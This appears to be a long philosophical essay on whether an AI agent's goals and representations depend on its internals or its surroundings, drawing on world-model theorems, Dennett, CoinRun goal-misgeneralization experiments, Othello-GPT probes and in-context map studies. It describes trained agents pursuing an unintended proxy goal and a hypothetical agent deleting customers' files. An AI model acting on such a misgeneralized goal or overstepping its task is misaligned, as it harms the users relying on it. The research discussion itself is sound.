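| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy must still have an accurate world model if its goals are deep enough. But an agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001, the bound on the model's error for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times P.

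An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every goal of this kind whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could recover them from the policy.

The experiment tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption. Even so, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 4%. This suggests the method can work without the theorem's strict assumption, at least in a very small environment.

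An agent needs to know less to pursue new goals than to deal with a changed environment. Suppose a lamp and a siren always come on together because one sets off the other. An agent can reach any goal in the building as it stands without knowing which sets off which, but it needs to know this if an engineer may cut the wire between them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that in almost any environment, the optimal policies for a wide enough range of such changes determine the causal structure that affects how well the agent achieves its goal.

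### One policy in two environments

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* infers something about an agent's policy from the agent's success in an environment. Although the paper's title makes the theorem sound like support for internalism, the theorem does not show that the policy by itself makes the agent's model a model of any particular place. The extraction method takes only the policy as input, so duplicates always yield the same numbers. But low regret is a relation between an agent and an environment. Suppose someone moves the agent to a building where the button works 20% of the time, and the agent has no chance to find this out. The method still returns roughly 0.7, but this is now a false model of the agent's surroundings, and the agent no longer satisfies the regret bound.

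However, the theorem limits how different two environments can be if one policy succeeds in both. When the regret bound holds in each, both true probabilities must be close to the same estimate, and so close to each other. For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and a probability near 0.7, the two probabilities can differ by at most about 0.14. This limit tightens as the agent can achieve deeper goals, so its policy suits fewer environments.

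This limit applies to the transition probabilities, not to what the states are. If world B had an alarm state wherever world A had an open-door state, and all the probabilities matched, the same policy would do equally well in both. The theorem takes as given which state is which, so it can be used to recover a probability of 0.7, but not to determine whether that probability concerns a door or an alarm.

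Richens and colleagues mention a version of their theorem that is closer to what an internalist wants. It requires the agent's behaviour to be nearly optimal according to the agent's own model, whereas the original requires the agent to do well in the real environment. The same method then recovers the agent's model, whether or not it is accurate. However, this version has to assume that the agent has a model, which the original theorem proves.

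They also criticise an older result, the *good regulator theorem*, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. They argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy must be deterministic. Such a policy may take the same action in every state, so by this standard the button-presser would count as a model of its world.

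### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, discusses the same issue using a thermostat, which he says turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He allows that a simple thermostat might have a handful of beliefs and desires, but denies that it has the concept of a boiler. It would work just as well connected to a refrigerator, with no internal change. Its states are about something being too high or too low, and what the thermostat is connected to determines what that something is.

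Dennett then imagines giving the device more kinds of input and more things it can do. Suppose it can also detect draughts, pick up the sound of people in the room and order fuel. It would then work very poorly as a refrigerator control. As its internal structure becomes richer, it fits fewer environments, and there is more reason to say that its states are about rooms and heating. The theorem quantifies this idea by limiting how much two environments can differ if one competent policy suits both.

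Neither argument narrows the suitable environments to one. Even the most complex thermostat would run as before if the radiators were filled with XYZ instead of water, provided that XYZ carried heat in the same way. The agent in the folder example has far more inputs and outputs than any thermostat, yet it fits both the live server and the disposable copy. Internal complexity makes ordinary confusions, such as between a room and a refrigerator, very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the philosophers' cases, because they stipulate a difference that the agent cannot detect.

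### Interpreting an agent

Dennett has a general answer to the question of which goals and beliefs an agent has. To predict a chess computer, people rarely study its circuits (the *physical stance*), and they may not know its program well enough to rely on how its designers meant it to work (the *design stance*). They take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent:

1. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
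2. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
3. Predict that it will act to achieve those desires in the light of those beliefs.

By default, the interpreter assumes that the system believes every truth that matters to it and that its experience has made available. To attribute a false belief, the interpreter must give a specific explanation of how the error arose. The interpreter also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and assumes less rationality where necessary. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs.

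This is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them. It provides the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. Dennett's rules don't allow an observer to start by assuming that an agent that always presses left hates doing so. A critic can object that building rationality into the method doesn't show that an agent is rational. The interpretationist replies that there is no further fact about the agent's goals for the method to miss.

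Interpretationists disagree about which facts the interpreter may use, and so about which facts fix what an agent's states are about. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter knows only a person's behaviour, with David Lewis, whose interpreter knows everything about the person as a physical system. Lewis's interpreter must work out the person's beliefs, desires and meanings from those physical facts. For AI systems, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts and any relevant facts about the environment.

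| Version | Base | Can duplicates in different places get different interpretations? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, as Chalmers describes him | behaviour | only if descriptions of behaviour mention the surroundings |
| Lewis | the physical facts about Karl | not if these stop at his skin |
| Dennett | behaviour, place in the world, purpose and experience | yes |
| Chalmers, for AI systems | computational facts and relevant environmental facts | yes |

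Davidson's verdict on the swampman is hard to reconcile with the view that behaviour alone fixes what a person's states are about, since the swampman behaves just like the man he replaces. The verdict suggests that Davidson also took a person's past into account.

Dennett's rules give different results for the buttons in the two worlds. If each agent has learned from experience what its button does, the interpreter should say that one wants the door open and the other wants the alarm to sound. The agents would then no longer be exact duplicates, unless what they learned left the same traces inside them.

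A system's behaviour, as interpreted by an appropriate scheme, fixes the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires that Chalmers attributes to chatbots. Which schemes are appropriate matters, because the scheme determines what counts as behaviour. If only the text that an agent outputs counts, the two agents in the folder example have the same quasi-desires, but if deleting customers' files counts as something the agent did, their quasi-desires might differ.

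### Does the button-presser have a goal?

Many critics think interpretationism attributes mental states too readily, and DeVita makes this argument about artificial systems in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes keeping much of Dennett's view but attributing mental states only when doing so reveals something that a description of the mechanism would miss. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only these cases. Describing them all as attempts to get food therefore shows what they have in common. A thermostat's mechanism already explains everything it does, so attributing mental states to it adds nothing. The same is true of the button-presser, because "it always presses left" predicts all its behaviour, and adding that it wants the door open predicts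 nothing more.

A causal definition of agency leads to a similar conclusion. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and they use this definition to derive an algorithm that finds agents in experimental data. Suppose the wires were swapped so that the right button opened the door. A system that wanted the door open, and could find out about the change, would start pressing right. The button-presser would keep pressing left, so it isn't an agent in this sense. A simple thermostat isn't one either, because if it were wired to a cooler instead of its boiler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold.

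For trained networks, the result again depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A network with fixed weights may keep pressing left after the swap, although retraining it with the new wiring would have produced a network that pressed right. If the training process counts as part of the system, the system adapts.

The definition relies on what a system would do under other conditions, and duplicates share these dispositions. It therefore largely supports internalism about whether something is an agent. It does less to settle which goal the agent has, since an agent that switches to a different button might want the door open or the draught that comes through it.

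Language models respond to changes far more flexibly than thermostats do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that models have internal representations, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are consistent enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They found the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Models have changed a great deal since then, and longer tasks with tools offer much more behaviour to interpret.

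### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiments on an ambiguous goal used small networks that played CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a reward of 10 only for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the episode. They tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In another experiment, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere and went to that corner.

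*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a similar result. It also found that a fairly small change in training prevented the failure. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach it wherever it was. Di Langosco and colleagues had found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

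An agent may collect a coin only because it is in the agent's path, so the number of coins collected can be misleading about the agent's goal. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the end. When the coin was in a random place, the agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it. The paper reports that another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any reward information, did generalise to the coin.

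The first agent's behaviour during training didn't determine whether its goal was to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. The two were the same event in every training level, so a reward for either would have made the same behaviour optimal. If an agent's goal is fixed only by what it has done so far, this agent's goal was indeterminate before anyone moved the coin.

If the base is instead the whole policy, the agent never had the goal of getting the coin. Its weights already determined what it would do on levels it had never seen, including that it would run past a coin in the middle. Moving the coin only revealed this disposition. The policy may still be consistent with several goals, such as reaching the end of the level, reaching a wall or moving right, and experimenters would have to build other levels to tell them apart.

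Selection theories of content may disagree, because training strengthened whatever led to reward, and the reward came from touching the coin. On these theories, the agent could have the goal of getting coins and be bad at achieving it, much as a frog that snaps at a pellet is still after food. The phrase "goal misgeneralization" fits both views, because it describes a mismatch between the agent's behaviour and what its designers intended.

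The disagreement is sharpest when identical networks were rewarded for different things. Suppose one engineer writes code that rewards touching the coin, and another writes code that gives the same reward for reaching the last square before the wall, where the coin always is during training. Their networks start with the same weights, play the same levels and get every reward at the same moment, so the finished networks are identical. On a selection theory in which goals depend on what caused the rewards, the first network has the goal of getting the coin and the second has the goal of reaching the end. If goals depend only on policy, the networks have the same goal. Moving the coin can't decide between the two theories, since both networks will run past it in the same way.

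## Which tests could tell the accounts apart?

Every behavioural test of internalism has the same limit as moving the coin in CoinRun. Given the same internal state and the same input, duplicates produce the same output or, if the software picks words at random, the same distribution of outputs. Both camps accept this, so for any result that such a test could produce:

**P(result | internalism) = P(result | externalism).**

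A result that is equally likely under two theories gives no reason to prefer either. Looking inside the duplicates doesn't help, because every internal measurement will match too.

A test can show that a proposed base is too small by finding two cases that match in the base but differ in content. No instrument measures content directly, so showing that the contents differ requires an extra premise, such as that a model's states differ in content if the model uses them in very different ways.

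A test can also show which description of an agent's goals best predicts what it does when something changes. Suppose an agent is clearing a folder when it gets a message that a customer has one of the files open. If its goal is to *empty the folder whatever is in it*, the chance that it keeps deleting might be 0.9. If its goal is to *remove files that nobody needs*, the chance might be 0.2. (Both numbers are invented.) If the agent stops, that is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 times as likely under the second description as under the first. But an internalist and an externalist might agree about how the agent would react to any message or change, and disagree only about whether its goal concerns the same thing as its duplicate's. They would then give the same probability to everything it might do, so the ratio would always be 1.

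### Four designs

Researchers can hold some facts about a system fixed and vary others in at least four ways:

- **Replay.** They save an agent's whole state, restart it in two environments, and let both copies run until their inputs differ.
- **New context.** They keep a model's weights and change the text it receives.
- **Different training.** They bring two networks to similar behaviour by different routes.
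- **Probe and intervene.** They read a property off a model's activations, then change the activations and see whether the output changes.

The second column of the table gives the measurements that all the accounts expect. The other columns give what each account implies about content.

| Design | Expected measurements | Weights alone fix content | Weights, activations and context fix content | Present surroundings also matter | Training history also matters |
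|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | same outputs until the inputs differ | same content throughout | same content until the inputs differ | content may differ from the start | same content until the inputs differ |
| New context | different activations and outputs | same content | content may differ | content may differ | content may differ, but words may keep the reference they inherited |
| Different training | similar outputs from insides that may not match | same content if the weights match | same content if all three match | same content if these and the surroundings match | content may differ even if everything else matches |
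| Probe and intervene | a different output if the model uses the state | same content before and after | content may differ | content may differ | content may differ, depending on what training selected the state to do |

Replay comes closest to the philosophers' thought experiments because it starts with real duplicates. Engineers could restart the folder agent on the live server and on the disposable copy. If the software picks words at random, they would have to compare many runs. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of issuing the delete command on either server, and they run it 100 times on each. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points, so a gap of five or even ten points would not be surprising.

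A much larger gap would not support externalism either. It would suggest that the runs weren't duplicates, perhaps because the agent got a clue about which server it was on. If the inputs differ, the engineers can compare descriptions of the agent's goal, as in the example of the customer's message, but both camps allow the two agents' contents to differ in that case.

Researchers can intervene by overwriting a model's activations in the middle of its computation. This lets them vary the activations while keeping the weights and the text the same, which is normally impossible because the model computes its activations from its weights and the text.

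### Othello-GPT

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the best-known experiment of this kind with an analogy. Suppose an animal calls out moves while you play the board game Othello, and nearly all of them are legal. You find that it has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the position on your board. You would conclude that it was using the seeds to keep track of the game. You could check by replacing one seed with the other sort and seeing whether the calls change.

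In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its input was one token per move, with no board or rules.

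After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues trained another version without the quarter of all possible games that begin with the move C5. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so memorisation alone does not explain the model's accuracy.

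They then looked for the board inside the model using *probes*, small programs trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Their probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. The table gives the lowest error rate for any layer. Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%.

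| Othello-GPT's training | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| none (random weights) | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a model's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's linguistic properties than the sentence itself does and, under a mild assumption, contain exactly as much. Likewise, the list of moves in an Othello game determines the position, and a short program can work it out, so a powerful enough probe might do so itself.

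The comparison with an untrained network is more informative, because it shows that training made the position much easier to extract. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that is present from information in a usable format. The signal leaving the retina, for example, contains information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process the signal further to make that information easy to extract.

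To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the position, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Over 1,000 positions that can't occur, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence because the model could not have learned how to handle those positions from examples of them.

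*Causal tracing* is a related method for locating the important activations in a network. Researchers corrupt part of the input so that the model no longer gives its usual answer. They then copy activations from a normal run into the corrupted run, one place at a time, and see which ones bring the answer back. In the folder example, they could replace the file names with noise and look for the activations that restore the delete command. This would help them find the vehicle, but not determine whether its content concerned the folder, the listing or the job.

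The Othello experiments can't test whether content depends on an agent's surroundings. Given the notation, a list of moves determines the position, so two runs with the same text always concern the same position. But a listing of forty file names doesn't determine which server the files are on.

### Harding's three conditions

Othello-GPT has become a standard example for philosophers who ask what an experiment must show before we can say that a network represents something. Goldstein and Levinstein use it as a case study, and argue that probes matter if representation consists in carrying information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. She gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the model's inputs:

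1. **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use.** The model uses this information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

She imagines the language model BERT judging whether sentences are grammatical. It rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. For this explanation to be true, BERT's activations must carry information about parts of speech, BERT must use that information to judge sentences, and those activations must misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes".

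Harding proposes testing for use by removing the information about the property while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged. If BERT then judges sentences just as well, it wasn't using the information. She also proposes testing for misrepresentation by intervening on the activations. If a researcher changed the activations for "waltzes" from those of a verb to those of a noun, and BERT then accepted the sentence, the researcher's explanation would be much more plausible.

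*Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions for information and use but drops the condition on misrepresentation. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so a test for whether a state represents something doesn't need a condition about error. It also objects that Harding's conditions are relative to a task, which a general theory of representation should avoid. Harding doesn't claim to offer such a theory. She calls her conditions building blocks, which supporters of different theories can specify differently.

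We still have a good reason to keep the third condition. Baker and colleagues describe someone who puts on glasses that flip everything she sees and then reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object as before, because each location still produces a distinct state. To explain her mistake, we have to say that her visual system got the location wrong.

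Othello-GPT seems to meet all three conditions. The probes provide evidence of information, and the interventions provide evidence of use. The interventions also produce apparent errors, since the model's activations then correspond to a black disc where the moves put a white one. In one example, the next layer changed the square back to its original colour, until Li and colleagues repeated the intervention in later layers. Wu requires a misrepresentation to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. Changing the square back looks a little like correcting a mistake, but the layer may just have recomputed the position from the earlier moves.

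Harding writes that content supervenes on its vehicle. Taken literally, this is internalism about patterns of activation, but it is hard to reconcile with the first condition of her framework. Whether a pattern carries information about parts of speech depends on which words are nouns and verbs, which depends partly on how people use them. She also wants her framework to suit theories on which content depends on a system's history.

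### Relabelling a small board

To train a probe, experimenters have to supply the right answer for each example. In Harding's framework too, they choose the possible labels before the test begins. So a successful probe can't show that their labels are the only ones that fit.

Imagine a board with two squares, each holding a black or a white disc, and a network with two activations that are each +1 or −1.

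| Activations | The actual board | Colours swapped | Two lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | black, black | white, white | on, on |
| +1, −1 | black, white | white, black | on, off |
| −1, +1 | white, black | black, white | off, on |
| −1, −1 | white, white | black, black | off, off |

A probe trained on any of the last three columns will be right every time. In general, let p(h) be the probe's answer for activations h, let z be the label the experimenter supplied, and let g be any rule that replaces each label with a different one and never merges two labels. Then:

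**g(p(h)) = g(z) if and only if p(h) = z.**

So the relabelled probe is right in exactly the same cases as the original. This is Newman's problem again, and here it affects an actual experimental method.

The swapped colours are wrong about the board, because the left square was black when the first activation was +1. But that is a fact about the board, not the network, and the experimenter used it to choose the labels. If the labels instead recorded whether it was raining during each game, the probe would do no better than chance. The experiment therefore rules out many possible contents, but it can't single out one of those that remain.

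Interventions don't remove the ambiguity either, because we can relabel the outputs along with the activations. In the full game of Othello, for example, we can reflect the board in the diagonal from A1 to H8, which swaps C5 with E3 and D6 with F4. The starting position and the rules stay the same, so every legal game turns into another legal game.

A second community might put the letters on the rows and the numbers on the columns, so that its "C5" names the square we call E3. Lists of random legal games would have the same statistics in both communities, and if the lists were identical, training on them could produce identical networks. Researchers in each community could label the squares by their own convention, train an equally accurate probe, change one square, and find that the network predicted exactly the moves they expected.

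Someone who thinks words inherit their reference will say that "C5" names different squares in the two networks' outputs. A structural internalist can reply that both networks represent the same position, and that there is no further fact about its orientation. The interventions would give the same results on either view.

The choice of labels can also change what researchers measure. Li and colleagues concluded from their linear probes' high error rates that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels. But "mine" and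 "theirs" fit the format of the model's activations much better.

If this format is evidence about content, it favours the labels "mine" and "theirs". That would narrow the choice further, using only facts inside the model. It would still not distinguish the original board from its reflection, since the labels work equally well for both.

### Words on a grid

Othello-GPT learned about the board during training, as its weights changed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied what a language model can learn from its context alone, with its weights fixed. They arranged common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid and took a random walk from word to neighbouring word. They gave only the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. The model had to continue the list, and any neighbour of the last word was a good answer.

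Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 tokens. As the list grew longer, these averages came to form a rough grid in the later layers. In a similar experiment, they arranged the words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were still close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26.

To measure the change, they used *Dirichlet energy*, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. If hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, then, counting each pair once:

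**E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbours i and j.**

Suppose the walk makes "apple" a neighbour of "car", and "car" a neighbour of "bird". If "apple", "car" and "bird" are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1² + 1² = 2. Swapping "car" and "bird" raises it to 2² + 1² = 5. The energy would be zero if all the words had the same activations, but in the experiment the activations remained distinct. The energy reached its lowest level shortly before the model became much better at predicting neighbours.

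Park and colleagues also ran a simple intervention. They moved the last word's activations to another word's average position along the two directions in which the average activations varied most. If the model was using this map, it should then have predicted neighbours of that other word. The table shows how often its top prediction was one of these neighbours.

| Change to the activations | Ring | Grid |
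|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 17% |
| random | 17% | 16% |
| moved in two directions | 61% | 57% |
| moved in three directions | 77% | 68% |

Park and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary, and conclude that the directions have some causal role but don't fully explain the model's predictions.

These results are further evidence against the view that the weights alone fix the content of a model's states. The weights stayed the same, yet the activations for "apple" and the predictions that depended on them changed with the text. Park and colleagues connect this with conceptual role semantics. On that view, "apple" had acquired a new meaning, at least for this task, because it had a new role.

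An externalist needn't accept that the word no longer refers to apples. A person who uses "apple" to label a station on a map can still use the word in its ordinary sense. The experiment with days of the week suggests that something similar is true of the model. Researchers already knew that language models arrange the days in a ring, in their usual order. Park and colleagues gave the model a list based on a ring with the days in a different order. Given enough text, the model followed the new order in its predictions. But the usual ring remained in the two directions along which its activations varied most, and the new ring appeared only in the next two.

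Someone who looked only at the first two directions might conclude that the context had changed nothing. The activations carried information about both orders, so that information alone can't determine which one they represented. The answer may depend on which order the model was using for the task.

### Information that a model cannot use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a map. They call a representation *inert* in a given context if researchers can decode it but it doesn't causally affect the model's response. They tested four models with publicly available weights, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13b, on words arranged in grids and lines.

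When the walk began the models' own replies and they only had to continue it, they reliably predicted a valid next word. They struggled when the same kind of walk appeared in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens. Yet by both of Lepori and colleagues' measures, the activations matched the layout about equally well in the two cases, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

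In a harder task, the models saw the walk, then examples of a rule such as "go two squares down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The four models did best on a four-by-four grid, where they got about 40% right. This isn't impressive, because a model could score 33% on the rule "go one square down" by picking any word that had appeared next to the given one. When Lepori and colleagues told the models where each word was, some of them got more than 75% right, so their main difficulty wasn't learning the rule.

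They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Some of these models did fairly well with lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models got nearly everything right when told the layout. Nobody outside the companies can examine these models' activations, so the experiment can't show whether they formed a map but failed to use it, or never formed one. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

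Theories of representation disagree about whether an inert map counts as a representation. On a theory that requires only information, the open models' activations represent the grid whether or not the models can use it. On Harding's conditions, they represent it for the task of continuing the list but perhaps not for the task of applying the rule. Her account's judging representation task by task seems to be an advantage, because a single verdict would hide this difference.

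The results also suggest that the activations for a word don't by themselves determine how a model uses them. Equally accurate maps led to good predictions in one prompt and poor ones in another. If use helps to fix content, the facts that fix it must include the rest of the context too. Internalists can accept this, since they count the context as inside the agent.

### Similar behaviour from different training

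Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random legal games and another on about 112,000 championship games, in which the players were trying to win. Both versions usually predicted legal moves, though the second had a higher error rate, 5.17%. They then changed each model's internal state for one square at a time and measured how much this altered the probability of the model's preferred move. In the version trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

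Checking only whether the moves were legal would have missed this difference. But the two versions also gave different probabilities to the legal moves, so their policies differed. The comparison shows that a rough description of behaviour leaves out facts about what a network uses. It does not show that two networks with the same policy can have different contents.

Different networks sometimes develop similar internal structure. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that the models learned highly similar board features and reached up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding. Structural internalists would expect these models to share much of their content. So would selection theorists, because all seven models learned to predict moves in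 the same game. The result is therefore good evidence that Othello-GPT was not a fluke, but it doesn't help decide between the two theories.

To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need identical networks with relevantly different histories, like those of the two engineers who rewarded different things in CoinRun. They could build such a pair on purpose, but any measurement would give the same result for both networks. If they resumed training with the coin in the middle of the level, the networks would soon diverge, because only one program would reward reaching the coin. Both camps expect this, so it wouldn't favor either account.

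### Where experiments stop

If differences in use make some difference to content, the experiments rule out the view that the weights alone fix content, and probably the view that the activations for a single word do. They also count against the view that the weights and text fix content without the activations, but only because researchers can overwrite the activations.

No experiment can show by itself that an agent's weights, activations and context fail to fix what its states are about. Two systems that match in all three will give the same results for as long as they match, even if their states are about different things. The same limit applies to accounts that add surroundings and training history. Researchers could confirm that two networks had the same weights, text, surroundings and training records, but they would still need a theory of content to say whether the networks' states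 were about the same things.

Experiments can still affect the philosophical argument indirectly. Someone who claims that a state represents the board because the model uses it in a certain way will have to give up the claim if the model turns out not to use it that way. A selection theorist needs to know what training rewarded. If researchers found that wide-content descriptions, such as "it knows where the file is", predicted the behaviour of many very different agents better than equally simple descriptions of their insides, they would have a practical reason to use wide content in their theories. An internalist could accept all of this and still deny that the agents' states really have wide content. The disagreement would then be about what makes one way of assigning content correct rather than merely useful.

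## Can an agent tell from the inside which environment it is in?

No experimenter can tell two internal duplicates apart by measuring them, but each duplicate might still be able to report what its own thoughts are about. People usually know what they are thinking without relying on observation, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such knowledge *privileged*. Externalism seems to threaten this knowledge. If Oscar's thought is about H2O only because of the liquid on his planet, he would apparently have to study that liquid to find out what he is thinking. Nobody does this, so either we don't know our own thoughts or externalism is false.

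### Reports that take over their content

Burge answered in 1988 that we can know something without knowing the conditions that make our knowledge possible. Someone can see that there is a cup on the table without first proving that the light is normal. Similarly, Oscar can know he is thinking that water is wet without knowing what connects his thought to water.

Burge explains how Oscar knows what he is thinking by arguing that a self-ascription takes its content from the thought it reports. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", he thinks that water is wet as part of the same thought. Whatever makes that part about H2O also makes the whole report about H2O, and on Twin Earth both would be about XYZ. Oscar therefore can't get the content wrong on either planet, even though he can't tell which planet he is on.

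The guarantee covers only a thought that Oscar has while he reports it, not what he thought last year. It also does not show that he believes the thought, since he might only be entertaining it.

### Switches that nobody notices

In 1989 Boghossian considered someone who moves between Earth and Twin Earth without noticing. On many externalist theories, her "water" thoughts come to be about XYZ once she has lived on Twin Earth for long enough. If someone explained the two liquids to her and asked which one she was thinking about, she couldn't tell by introspection. Boghossian argues that she therefore lacks privileged knowledge of her own thoughts.

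Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens reply that she can know that she is now thinking that water is wet, even if she can't tell whether she had the same thought on Earth. They seem to be right about each thought on its own, but this leaves her knowing rather little, just as a lost hiker who says "I am here" is always right but still doesn't know where he is.

Other externalists, including Warfield and Sawyer, argue that such switches are merely hypothetical and so don't threaten anyone's actual self-knowledge. Peter Ludlow answers that they really happen. For example, someone who travels between the United States and England may not know that "chicory" means different things in the two countries. McCulloch, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also objects that externalists can't rely on Twin Earth and then dismiss switching cases as fiction. This objection is weaker than it looks,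 because a supervenience claim covers every possible case, however strange, whereas knowing something may only require ruling out mistakes that could easily happen. But engineers routinely move software agents between servers and companies, so an AI agent could easily be switched.

An unnoticed switch can also make a thinker's reasoning invalid. Suppose an agent works at the company where "exports" covers only temporary files, and writes "Exports are temporary files" in its notes. Someone then moves it to the company where the word also covers permanent records. Its new operator writes, "This folder contains exports," and the agent concludes that the folder contains temporary files. If the word in the notes keeps its old meaning while the operator's word has the new one, the argument uses "exports" in two senses and is invalid. A duplicate that stayed at the first company and went through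 the same steps would have a valid argument. Neither agent can tell from its text whether its argument is valid.

David Sosa argues that externalists therefore can't hold both that duplicates make the same inferences and that thinkers can know without investigation whether their thoughts follow from one another. Sandy Goldberg suggests giving up the second claim. This is a drawback for externalists, but people already misjudge whether their thoughts follow from one another when they don't notice that a word has two senses.

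### McKinsey's argument

In 1991 Michael McKinsey argued that externalism combined with privileged self-knowledge would give people far too much knowledge. One version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Oscar can know without investigation that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. If externalism is true, he can know by philosophical reflection that he could have this thought only if his surroundings contained water, or other people who talked about it.
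3. So he can work out from his armchair that water or those other people exist.

The conclusion is hard to accept, because finding out what exists outside us normally takes observation. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye reject the second step. They say that Oscar could draw the conclusion only if he also knew that his concept of water picks out a natural kind, which he can't know without investigation. Someone on Boghossian's Dry Earth, where the liquid in the taps is an illusion, would be just as confident that their own concept picked one out. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept that Oscar may be justified in both premises, but deny that this justification carries over to the conclusion. Sawyer accepts the conclusion and allows that we can know some things about our surroundings without investigating them.

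McLaughlin and Tye seem to give the best of these replies, because they identify the empirical fact that Oscar would need. Their reply also weakens the original worry, since Oscar can know what he is thinking, in Burge's sense, without knowing the facts that give the thought its content.

### An agent restarted somewhere else

Suppose engineers save the agent from the folder example just after it has read the listing, and restart it once on the live server and once on the disposable copy. They ask each agent which folder it is thinking about, and both answer, "The exports folder that I just listed." If Burge's account applies to them, both answers are true, whichever folders they concern. But the answers are equally likely in the two places:

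**P(answer | live server) = P(answer | disposable copy).**

An operator who thought there was a 30% chance that the tools reached the live server should still think so after reading the agent's answer. A self-report can therefore be correct without giving any information about where the agent is.

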